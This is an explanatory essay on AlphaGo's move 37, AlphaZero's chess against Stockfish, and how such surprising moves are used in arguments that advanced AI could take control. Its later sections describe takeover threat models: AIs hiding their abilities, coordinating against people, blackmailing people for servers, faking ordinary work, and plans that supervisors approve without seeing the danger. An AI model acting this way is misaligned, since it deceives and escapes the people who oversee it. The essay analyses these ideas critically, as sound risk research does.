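# AlphaGo's move 37 and the argument that advanced AI would find strategies people cannot foresee

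## What did AlphaGo and AlphaZero play that surprised the experts?

In March 2016, the computer program AlphaGo played a five-game match of the board game Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. Professional commentators first took AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, played on 10 March, for a mistake. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one. In 2017 DeepMind, the Google-owned London company that built AlphaGo, followed it with AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a champion chess program, in a style that strong players found unfamiliar.

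Writers on the risks of AI often cite these games to argue that a system much more capable than people would find plans that people could neither anticipate nor guard against. That is one premise in takeover arguments, which hold that one or more AI systems could gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. How well the games support the premise depends a good deal on what the programs played and how they arrived at it.

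### Go and the fifth line

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. Players aim to wall off empty points as territory. Black moves first, so White received 7.5 points in compensation in Seoul.

Players number the lines of the board from the edge inwards. Territory takes the fewest stones to enclose in the corners and along the sides, where the edge forms part of the boundary, so most opening moves go on the third or fourth line. A stone on the third line secures territory along the side, while one on the fourth gives up some of that territory for influence over the centre.

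AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, one line farther from the edge, so that it presses the enemy stone down. The opponent usually crawls along underneath and collects territory, while the attacker builds a wall facing the centre. Against a stone on the third line, that is often a fair trade. Against a stone on the fourth line, the shoulder hit lands on the fifth and the opponent gets an extra row of territory. Traditional teaching held that no wall was worth that much territory. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints part of an interview in which David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalled that Go players learn very young to play the shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line.

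### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every line of play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how AlphaGo reduced the search with two kinds of neural network, a type of program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted by training on examples. The paper covers the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015. The version that played Lee Sedol five months later had a similar design.

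The policy network gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing. DeepMind first trained it to imitate people, using 160,000 games that highly ranked players had played on an online Go server. For each position, training raised the probability of the move the player had chosen. On positions not used in training, the network's first choice matched the player's 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program.

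The next stage was self-play, in which a copy of the imitating network played more than a million games against its own earlier versions. Training made the moves from won games more probable and the moves from lost games less probable, whether or not human players would have chosen them. The resulting network beat the imitating network in more than 80% of their games.

The value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position. DeepMind trained it to predict the eventual winner, using 30 million positions that each came from a separate game of self-play. An earlier attempt with complete human games failed because successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result, so the network memorised outcomes instead of learning to evaluate positions.

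AlphaGo used these networks in a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies to decide which move to play. It ran many simulations, each starting from the current position and following promising moves for both sides to a position at the edge of the tree explored so far. AlphaGo evaluated that position with the value network, then used a much faster, cruder policy to play the game out to the end and recorded who won. It averaged the two results and used the average to update its estimate of every move along the path.

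At each step of a simulation, AlphaGo follows the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P(a) is the prior probability that the policy network gives the move before any search. N is the number of earlier simulations through the position, n(a) is the number of those that took move *a*, and c is a constant, 5 in the version that played Fan Hui. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as more simulations take the move. A high prior therefore makes the search try a move early but has little effect later. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move that the most simulations took.

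An invented position with two candidate moves shows the effect. Move A looks natural and has a prior of 0.99, while move B has a prior of 0.01. Suppose simulations through A average 0.10, a 55% chance of winning, and those through B average 0.30, a 65% chance. An untried move counts as 0. The first 121 simulations all go to A. By then A's score has fallen to 0.10 + 5 × 0.99 × 11/122, or 0.546, and B's has risen to 5 × 0.01 × 11, or 0.550. So the search tries B, gets a better result than it has been getting from A, and returns to B more and more often.

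| Simulations so far | Through move A | Through move B |
|---|---|---|
| 121 | 121 | 0 |
| 500 | about 470 | about 30 |
| 1,000 | about 760 | about 240 |
| 2,400 | about 1,200 | about 1,200 |
| 10,000 | about 2,470 | about 7,530 |

A program that stopped after 1,000 simulations would play A. With 10,000 it plays B. If B's prior were one in ten thousand and nothing else changed, B would get its first visit only after some 58,000 simulations. That is a long wait but a feasible one, since the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors and a single processor thread could play out about 1,000 games a second. AlphaGo also extended its search whenever the most visited move and the highest-valued move differed, which gives a late riser extra time. (Real searches are messier than the example. Values shift as the tree deepens, and AlphaGo rescaled its priors before using them.)

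AlphaGo's search took its priors from the network trained to imitate people, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues had tried both, and the imitating network worked better inside the search, presumably because people spread their attention over a range of promising moves while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. The value network did come from self-play. So for AlphaGo to play a move that hardly any human would play, the lookahead and the evaluations had to outweigh a human-derived prior. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* concludes that the move's Q, the search's estimate of its value, must have been very high. The essay also raises the question of whether the same program would have repeated the move in the same position, since the search involves random sampling, but the game record can't settle that.

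### The game of 10 March 2016

AlphaGo had Black. Each side had two hours, then three overtime periods of 60 seconds.

AlphaGo had already broken with convention several times before move 37. Kierulf (2016) described these moves in *AlphaGo Don’t Care* on the day of the game. At move 13, AlphaGo played at the top of the board, where professionals would first have extended along the bottom. At move 15, it played a peep, a threat to cut two enemy stones apart, which players normally save until much later. Kierulf thought that move 29 and then the shoulder hit made sense of the early peep, and that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there.

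Towards the end of the first hour, Aja Huang, the DeepMind researcher who placed AlphaGo's stones, put a black stone on the fifth line in a largely open area on the right side of the board. One of the match commentators double-checked the screens for an error, according to Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*. Silver, who was in Seoul, remembered Go players wondering whether Huang had misplaced the stone. Michael Redmond, an American professional of the top rank commentating in English, called the move creative.

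The move also surprised DeepMind's own staff. Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, was watching in the London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the game to the room. Lanctot told Dharna and colleagues that Baker was taken aback, paused, and then tried to work out why the program might have chosen the move. The group spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan could be.

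Lee took a long time to reply, about twelve or fifteen minutes depending on the retelling. The accounts that DeepMind and Google published give no figure, so the exact length remains unsettled. Lee was away from the table for part of the pause, on an allowed break during which his clock kept running, according to a report quoted in the blog post *Our creative, beautiful, unpredictable machines*. The retellings may differ partly because not everyone counted the break.

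The game lasted nearly five hours. Lee resigned after 211 moves, when he was only a few points behind, according to RealKM's *How Google’s AlphaGo Beat a Go World Champion*. He told the press conference that he was speechless and had never felt ahead. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that AlphaGo's estimate had favoured a win from about the middle of the game, when the professional commentators could not tell who was leading. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) took this as evidence that the program could judge positions, which had been the main weakness of earlier Go programs.

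Accounts differ on how far move 37 decided the game. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive because a hundred or so moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Observers on the day gave other explanations. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean professional quoted by Hassabis (2016) in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, thought Lee had played safe and then lost through mistakes in overtime. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) attributes the loss to middle-game play in the centre. These explanations can all be partly right, since a wall facing the centre is supposed to help in the middle game. But a win 174 moves later does not by itself prove that a move was good. Stronger programs provide better evidence. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), at least one of them, KataGo, would have made one exchange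 first and then played the same move.

DeepMind's 2018 post *AlphaZero*, about the later program, quotes Lee as saying he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities until he saw move 37: "Surely AlphaGo is creative."

The best-known number about the move is one in ten thousand. Google's post at the end of the match gave this as the chance of a human playing the move, and Fan Hui, who had become an adviser to DeepMind, said that it came from AlphaGo's calculations. Some retellings give other odds, but these two sources, both close to the program, agree. The number is a prior probability, like the one in the formula above. The policy network, which was trained on human games, estimated how likely a strong player was to choose that point.

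The one-in-ten-thousand figure measures how unusual move 37 was by human standards, not how likely AlphaGo was to play it or how good it was. It came from a network trained on online games, not from a count of players. The network's published test measured how often its first choice matched the human's, which is weak evidence of its accuracy for very rare moves. When Silver and colleagues illustrated the network's output for a position from an informal game against Fan Hui, they printed only probabilities above 0.1%, so a move at 0.01%, like move 37, would not have appeared. Google gave the same one-in-ten-thousand figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won.

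### AlphaZero, with no human games

Fan Hui said of move 37 that AlphaGo's decisions were "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play." That fits DeepMind's later programs better than the one that played the move, whose search still began from human habits. The first program without those habits was AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017. It studied no human games, and after three days of training it beat an older AlphaGo by 100 games to none, as Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* reported. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game.

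AlphaZero has one network with two outputs: a probability for each move, and an estimate *v* of the result, where a win is +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The search works much as in AlphaGo, but without the fast playouts to the end of the game. Training starts from random numbers, so the first games are random play. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

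plus a small penalty that keeps the network's weights from growing large. The first term pulls the estimate *v* towards the actual result *z*. The second pulls the network's move probabilities *p* towards π, the share of visits that the search gave to each move. This second correction matters most for surprising moves. In the invented position above, the search ended by preferring B to A. AlphaZero's training would then raise B's prior, and in later games the search would reach B sooner and have time to look beyond it. AlphaGo's imitating network, once trained, never received corrections of this kind. DeepMind also added random noise to the priors during training so that the search would sometimes try moves the network had written off.

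Silver described the process as millions of "micro discoveries" stacked on top of each other. People already knew many of them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero independently discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings and played them frequently during training. AlphaGo Zero also discovered the standard human corner sequences in Go, then dropped some of them for its own alternatives.

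AlphaZero trained at chess for about nine hours and passed Stockfish after four. DeepMind generated the training games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, and a single chip would have needed about five years to do the same work.

### The matches with Stockfish

Stockfish had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, the main contest between chess programs. Like Deep Blue, which beat the human world champion in 1997, it combined a very fast search with an evaluation formula that programmers and strong players had refined by hand. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined about 60,000 and relied on its network to pick the ones worth examining.

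The usual measure of the distance between two players is the Elo rating, a number for playing strength. The gap between two ratings gives the expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 230 points gives 0.79, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. The formula also works backwards, from a match score to the gap it implies.

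DeepMind ran two main matches. Silver and colleagues reported the first in December 2017. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported the second a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018).

| | First match (2017) | Second match (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute for every move | 3 hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
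| Stockfish ran on | 64 threads, 1 GB of hash memory | 44 processor cores, as in the championship |
| AlphaZero won, drew, lost | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Implied Elo lead | 100 | about 52 |

Critics, including Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, objected strongly to the conditions of the first match. Stockfish was built to spend longer on critical decisions, but it had a fixed minute for every move, which made its time management useless. It had one gigabyte of hash memory, where a chess program stores positions it has already evaluated, and this was very little for 64 threads. The version used was a year old and had no opening book, the library of prepared first moves that chess programs often use.

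The second match addressed most of these complaints by using a normal clock and the championship's hardware. DeepMind also ran matches against a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and a variant with a strong opening book, and AlphaZero won those too. Still, the critics had a point, because AlphaZero's implied lead in the main match fell by about half, to 52 Elo points. Draws are so common in top-level chess that they compress Elo gaps, so a 52-point lead is more significant than it sounds. Under the original conditions, AlphaZero lost none of the 100 match games, but it lost 24 of 1,200 further games that began from popular human openings.

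It is harder to settle whether the hardware gave AlphaZero an unfair advantage. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's chips, which Stockfish could not have used, and there is no way to convert the power of one kind of machine into that of the other. The best answer in Silver and colleagues is that AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. Whatever allowance one makes for the hardware, AlphaZero had learned from only the rules and was at least a match for Stockfish, the best program that decades of human refinement had produced.

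Chess players were more interested in how AlphaZero won. They measure material in pawns. A knight or bishop is worth about three, a rook five and a queen nine. Giving up a piece is ordinary if it forces checkmate or wins the material back within a few moves. AlphaZero gave up material for advantages that took far longer to show.

In one of the example games from the 2017 match against Stockfish, AlphaZero, playing White, was already a pawn down when its knight came under attack beside Stockfish's king. At move 19 it left the knight there and made a quiet move with a rook. Stockfish's king took the knight, and no forced win followed. AlphaZero brought its other rook to the centre, and at move 26 it withdrew its queen to the corner of the board. In return for the knight, AlphaZero had an exposed enemy king and an opponent that could not get its pieces out. One of Stockfish's knights stayed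 on its starting square until move 36, and one of its rooks never moved. AlphaZero captured that rook at move 39, which put it ahead in material, and won at move 56.

In another game from the same match, AlphaZero gave up a pawn in the first eight moves. By move 45, Stockfish's queen, its strongest piece, was stuck in a corner behind an advanced white pawn. AlphaZero then gave up a rook for a knight, and Stockfish eventually gave up its queen for a rook.

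A hand-built chess evaluation that starts from piece values tends to score a position against the side that has sacrificed material, unless the search looks far enough ahead to reach the compensation. AlphaZero's network has no table of piece values and evaluates a position only by estimating how the game will end. It can therefore favour a side that is a rook down but has trapped the opponent's queen, if positions like that led to wins in self-play. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who analysed thousands of AlphaZero's games with Natasha Regan, told DeepMind that traditional programs make few obvious mistakes but can drift when a position has no solution they can calculate, and that AlphaZero was at its best in those positions.

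Silver and colleagues also published snapshots of one search, taken at points from a hundred to a million simulations. AlphaZero was choosing its 30th move in a game against Stockfish. The search explored pushing a pawn to c6, but AlphaZero eventually advanced a different pawn, to d5.

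## How do surprising moves enter arguments about AI takeover?

AlphaGo could do nothing except choose a point on a Go board. To get from its play to a loss of human control over the future, an argument needs several more steps, and people who cite the games rarely spell them all out. The part about surprise runs as follows:

1. Game programs found strong moves that experts did not foresee.
2. They found those moves because they searched and judged positions better than the experts did, and not because of something peculiar to Go or chess.
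3. A sufficiently capable AI would search and judge better than people in the real world too.
4. So such an AI could find plans that people would neither anticipate nor block.

The first step is well supported, since move 37 surprised the experts and later computer analysis supported it. The second step fits DeepMind's account of how AlphaGo chose its moves. Most of the disagreement is about whether AI's superiority at board games would extend to the real world.

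Better search produces surprises only where human play leaves room for improvement. Nobody will find a new way to win at noughts and crosses, because people already play it perfectly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares allow for this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on why they expect superintelligence to kill everyone. They define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every problem of predicting the world or steering it towards a chosen outcome. The definition covers only problems where it is possible to do substantially better than people, according to the passages in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review*. A game of Go can't show how much room for improvement the real world leaves, which remains an open question.

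An AI would not have to be better than people at everything to take over. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points out that Stockfish beats any human at chess even though, in some positions, it has weaknesses that a beginner can see.

Even if people would fail to anticipate a plan, it also doesn't follow that they would fail to block it. A good safe can stop a robbery that nobody at the bank had imagined.

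Suppose that all four steps hold. They establish only that an AI could think of such a plan. Takeover needs three further premises:

5. The AI has a motive, meaning a goal that control over people would serve.
6. It has access to the means of carrying out the plan, such as computers, money, machines or people who will act for it.
7. No opponent of comparable ability, human or machine, stops it.

In AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in Seoul, DeepMind gave the program both a goal and the means to act on it. It had trained AlphaGo to win, and Aja Huang placed each stone where the program chose. Lee turned out to be the weaker player. Move 37 is therefore evidence only about capability, not about whether an AI would have goals that conflict with people's or whether anyone would give it the means to act on them.

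An AI could reach almost any goal more easily with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off, so an AI with the wrong goals would have a reason to seek control, whatever those goals were. This is the usual argument that an AI would have a motive to take over, and it doesn't depend on surprising moves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, makes this argument in *The Problem* (December 2024). A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls the central thesis unproven and treats the difficulty of giving an AI the right goals and the AI's chances of overthrowing humanity as separate open questions. That division seems right, and surprising moves bear on the second question.

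The lack of an equal opponent is easy to overlook because AlphaGo played move 37 against a human. A second AI might anticipate or counter a plan that people could not. AlphaZero's chess looked strange to strong human players, yet Stockfish drew most of the games in their longer match. Defenders of takeover arguments reply that rival AIs would be little help if they worked together out of a shared interest in removing people from control. That may be true, but it is another claim about motives, and the games provide no evidence for or against it.

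### Yudkowsky's essay during the match

The fullest early statement of the argument from surprise is *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016), which appeared before the match was over. Yudkowsky wrote it after the second game and posted it on Facebook while AlphaGo was winning the third. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, republished it on 15 March.

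Yudkowsky's essay discusses how people judged the first two games and never mentions move 37. Strong professionals had analysed both games as level, or as good for Lee, until the advantage seemed to shift to AlphaGo late on. Yudkowsky suspected that Lee's chance of winning had instead been shrinking slowly through slightly wrong moves, and that the professionals had failed to see it. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning, and a win by half a point counted as much as a win by twenty, so it gained nothing by building up the visible lead in territory by which people recognise a winning position.

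Yudkowsky used the games to illustrate two concepts central to the argument. Cognitive uncontainability means that an agent's best option is one an observer did not consider. AlphaGo searched more moves than a professional has time to, so it often chose a move the professional had never evaluated. In strong cognitive uncontainability, an observer who is shown the option still cannot see why it would work. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo's games included this too, since professionals saw the moves and failed to recognise their strength, sometimes even afterwards.

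A little notation makes the difference exact. Let O be the set of options the observer has considered, and let V(a) be the observer's estimate of how well option *a* would serve the agent. The observer then expects the agent to do about as well as

the largest V(a) among the options in O

Let a\* be the agent's best option. In the ordinary case, the observer's forecast is too low only because a\* is missing from O. Showing the observer a\* corrects the forecast, because V(a\*) is high. In the strong case, adding a\* to O does not change the forecast, because V(a\*) is low. The observer lacks the knowledge to work out what a\* would do, much as someone from the eleventh century could study the diagram of an air conditioner and not see how it would cool a house.

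This distinction matters for supervising a capable AI by reading its plans before it acts. A supervisor who could never have thought of a dangerous plan can still recognise the danger on reading it, if the plan is uncontainable only in the ordinary sense. If the plan is uncontainable in the strong sense, the supervisor can read every step and approve it without seeing the danger.

Yudkowsky granted that Go is much less rich than the real world and that people know its rules completely. He concluded that surprises should be larger in complicated domains that people understand poorly, such as the brain of a human gatekeeper whose job is to keep an AI confined. This extrapolation is reasonable, but the games only show that the effect exists in a small, fully known domain. They don't measure how fast it grows in larger ones.

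Yudkowsky also wrote that when people are up against something smarter than they are, "you don't always know that you've lost" until the end. In his account, AlphaGo was not hiding its strength, because it had trained against versions of itself and probably had no model of human opponents. Its wins looked close partly because it played to win regardless of the margin, and partly because strong humans facing a better player protect the territory they can see while giving up winning chances they can't. He expected a capable AI whose goals conflicted with its programmers' to behave differently, since it would have a reason to conceal its abilities until it was nearly certain to win. The games therefore illustrate losing without warning but provide no evidence of deliberate concealment. They are an imperfect illustration even of that, since Lee said after the second game that he had never felt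 ahead, and he may have read the position better than the commentators did.

After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the essay saying that the loss had at least partly invalidated it. He suggested there might be a wide range of ability in which a machine is superhuman in some respects but still flawed enough for a person to understand, exploit and sometimes beat. He called this range the Kasparov Window, after the chess champion who lost to Deep Blue. In a second note, at the end, he said the games might have looked close because of a quirk of AlphaGo's search method rather than especially efficient play. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to follow but a few really were stupid.

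Yudkowsky had laughed at the professionals for thinking AlphaGo made mistakes. He credited the program with instrumental efficiency, which means that an observer cannot reliably find better ways to achieve the agent's goal than the ones it chooses. After the fourth game, nobody could tell from a move's strangeness alone whether it was deep or a mistake. He maintained that chess programs had left this flawed stage years earlier, so the original argument still held for chess.

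The fourth game also showed that the weaker player can surprise the stronger one. By Google's figures, a human was as unlikely to choose Lee's winning move 78 as move 37, so AlphaGo's search had presumably spent few simulations on it. A better player more often has an option its opponent hasn't considered, but a weaker player can have one too.

### Who cites the games, and for what

Three days after the match ended, *Google's Go victory shows AI thinking can be unpredictable* (Tapson, 2016) drew a similar argument from the surprising move in the second game. Jonathan Tapson, of Western Sydney University, argued that until an AI does something utterly unexpected, people don't realise how limited their view of the possibilities was. He imagined an AI that trades shares. He expected it to rediscover every known way of raising returns, including illegal ones such as coordinated trading to move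 a price, and to find some that no trader had thought of. Tapson asked how anyone could forbid a method that nobody had described, and thought it "farcical" to expect people to predict or manage the worst behaviour of such systems.

Tapson overstated the search involved when he wrote that the AI would explore the entire space of possible moves, since AlphaGo examined only a tiny, well-chosen part of it. A regulator can also ban an outcome, such as a rigged price, without listing every way of producing it. But Tapson's worry doesn't depend on an exhaustive search, and a rigged price is harder to detect when nobody knows what kind of trading to look for. He was writing about lawbreaking and loss of oversight, and did not claim that a trading program would take control of anything beyond its trades.

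Over time the move became shorthand. The forum post *What was so great about Move 37?* uses it to mean an AI with effective ideas that no human would ever consider, though its writer admits to knowing almost nothing about Go or the move's details. Ten years after the match, in *The Day After Move 37*, Brodski (2026) recalled the move as "the act of an alien mind" and the moment when progress in AI stopped feeling theoretical. He added that AlphaGo was powerless outside Go, and he made no argument about takeover.

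In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen conveys how capable artificial superintelligence could be by asking his audience to picture move 37 repeated "a trillion-fold, pervasive across multiple domains in the world". Nielsen thinks a superintelligence might escape human control, but he argues that the debate focuses too much on that possibility. He thinks the basic danis the power such systems confer, no matter who wields it. In his main example, a doomsday cult asks an obedient AI with no plan of its own to design a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola, and everyone dies.

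The longer cases for AI takeover rely more on chess than on Go. MIRI's *The Problem* does not mention move 37. It uses Stockfish to show how a system can pursue a goal persistently, changing its plans around every obstacle and producing "brilliant feints and novelties". It then quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, who compares the world to a larger chessboard on which machines may one day take in more information and look further ahead than people. Russell says people should expect to lose when that happens. MIRI adds that real life offers far more options than chess, so people could anticipate a hundred new kinds of attack and still have foreseen only a tiny fraction of what is possible. This is nearly the purest form of the claim that advanced AI would find plans people cannot foresee, and MIRI supports it with an analogy to chess and an appeal to the size of the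 world, without citing any particular surprising move.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use chess in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They observe that the chess engine Stockfish's moves are hard to predict but its victory is easy to predict, an instance of what Yudkowsky calls Vingean uncertainty. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes the book's best guess that a superintelligence would attack with "weird technology" that people didn't think was possible. Quirk also reports the book's examples from the history of technology, which are the Aztecs facing guns and an ancient blacksmith who learns to build a refrigerator.

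These examples support a somewhat different claim than move 37 does. The Aztecs were at a disadvantage partly because they had not foreseen guns and partly because they had none, and a warning shortly beforehand would not have given them any. Lee had the same stones as AlphaGo and the same choice of empty points, so AlphaGo's advantage came entirely from choosing better moves. The Go match is therefore a better test of whether superior thinking alone can win, though it is a poorer guide to a conflict in which one side also has better weapons.

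The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* also uses AlphaZero, but to argue the opposite. It accepts that AlphaZero would easily beat a team of all the world's grandmasters, yet concludes from the example that "superintelligence is not omnipotence".

### The separate claim about speed

Writers on AI risk also cite computer Go to show how quickly AI can pass human level. They often make this claim alongside the one about surprise, but the evidence for it is different. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo played Lee only five months after it played Fan Hui, and joked that AI had been about as good as the best human players for "a week in late January".

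MIRI uses Go only as an example of rapid progress. It says that within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest, and cites AlphaGo Zero's three days of training. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) gives a longer history. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it a head start of 11 stones. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. Alexander suggests that AI in general might develop the same way, performing weakly for decades and then moving quickly through the range of human ability.

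The claim that AI would surpass humans quickly is independent of the claim that its strategies would surprise them. Chess programs took decades to overtake the best humans, and AlphaZero's sacrifices still surprised people. A program could also far surpass human level in a month by playing the moves that people already consider best and making fewer errors. Rapid progress would leave people less time to prepare, and surprising strategies would make it harder to know what to prepare for.

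Some of the disagreement over MIRI's conclusion is about how fast AI capabilities will rise, and move 37 doesn't support either side. A commenter on the forum copy of *The Problem* objected that the text relies on a very fast rise and that some of its arguments for that rise are invalid. Without that assumption, the commenter thought, the case for halting superintelligence for a long time would be weaker, though the danger might still be very large.

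### Takeover arguments that do not need surprise

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguishes an argument for AI takeover that relies on superior planning from one that doesn't. He first recaps what he calls the standard case, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent AI could improve itself, break into computers around the world, manipulate people, build new weapons, and make better plans than humans could imagine. Karnofsky then sets aside these superhuman abilities and assumes AIs with roughly human ones.

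Karnofsky's replacement argument is based on how many AIs could run at once. Training a large AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky uses estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and supposes that someone trains the first human-level AI around 2036. The computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on the same machines. If they coordinated against people, they might win through their numbers, using only plans that a clever human could have devised.

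Karnofsky admits that a takeover would be harder if people could switch off the computers, but he expects a large population of AIs to find some way round this. They might persuade or blackmail people into renting property and servers for them, or pretend to do ordinary work on a company's machines while doing something else. These methods might be hard to detect, but people can foresee them, as Karnofsky does here.

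Karnofsky's argument has its own weak points. The number of AI copies depends on estimates of training and running costs that could be badly wrong, and the conclusion depends on the copies acting together against people. He openly assumes the motive for this, for the sake of argument, to ask only whether such an attack could succeed. Doubts about whether human experience of Go carries over to the world do not affect his argument.

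MIRI makes a comparable argument from speed of thought. It asks the reader to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant human scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. In a week, they would do about 190 years of thinking. MIRI concedes that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time. It expects the scientists to work around this by planning carefully and running quick experiments on very small machines or organisms. Such a nation would surely produce inventions that surprised everyone else, but its advantage would not depend on the surprise, since an eleventh-century army that understood rifles perfectly would still lose to one that had them.

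Another version of the argument comes from competitive games. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* describes getting better at such a game as making fewer mistakes, and notes that a weaker player can usually find a reason for an expert's move. On this view, an AI could beat people consistently with moves that look sensible to everyone, as a professional beats a good amateur.

The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes the argument furthest from move 37. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people. Firms needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Competition pushes firms and governments to hand more roles to AI, because those that hold back fall behind.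 As people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to defend their influence in the others. In this argument, no AI has to plan a takeover, and people may lose control gradually rather than at an identifiable moment.

Nielsen gives examples of how readily people delegate to automated systems. Trading algorithms contributed to the 2010 Flash Crash, when markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. The Soviet Union designed a system called Dead Hand to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if an attack killed its leaders. He doubts that people could simply switch off an AI system that much of society relied on, because powerful interests would depend on it too.

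The main difficulty for the argument is that a gradual loss of control would happen largely in the open. People would have many chances to notice and object, so competitive pressure would have to be strong enough to overcome their objections repeatedly. Whether it would be depends on politics and economics, and hardly at all on the quality of an AI's strategy.

### What surprise adds

So takeover arguments do not need the premise that an AI would find unforeseeable plans, but if the premise is true, the danger could start earlier, when AIs have fewer resources. Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs in numbers comparable to a large country's population, and the argument about gradual takeover depends on institutions having already handed over much of their work. A single system that could find plans far better than any people can think of might be dangerous while people still owned nearly all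 the computers, money and weapons. How dangerous it would be depends on how far good strategy can make up for a lack of resources, which a game with equal sides, such as Go, doesn't test.

The premise also weakens the common objection that a program on a server has no way to gain power because people cannot think of one. The commentators in Seoul would have made the same mistake if they had concluded that Black had no good move on the right side of the board because they had not considered a fifth-line shoulder hit. Failing to find a plan is still some evidence that none exists, especially after many capable people have looked hard, but it is weaker evidence when the AI is better at finding plans than all of them.

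If an argument relies on a plan that nobody can foresee, nobody can check whether the plan would work. Karnofsky's routes to takeover are specific enough to argue about. A sceptic can ask how an AI would pay for servers without anyone tracing the money, and a company can tighten its controls in response. If the reply to every such measure is that the AI would think of something else, the argument no longer depends on any fact about the measures. It then needs separate reasons to believe that a better plan exists and is within the AI's reach. In Go, people can get such reasons by having a stronger program analyse the position.

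## How can anyone expect to lose without foreseeing how?

Someone playing a much stronger chess player expects to lose but usually can't say which moves will beat them. The expectation comes from knowing how strong the opponent is, so it can be reasonable even if nobody can find the winning plan. Arguments that AI would take over from humanity through strategies people can't foresee use the same reasoning. Whether it applies to AI depends on what makes the weaker player's expectation reasonable.

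### Vinge's rejected story

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge met the problem when he considered writing about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. He never wrote that story, but he once tried a similar one, and the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A writer can say that a character is a genius, but has to think of the character's best ideas in order to show them. Vinge expected the same difficulty with the real future, and wrote that once greater intelligences existed, the world would "pass beyond our understanding".

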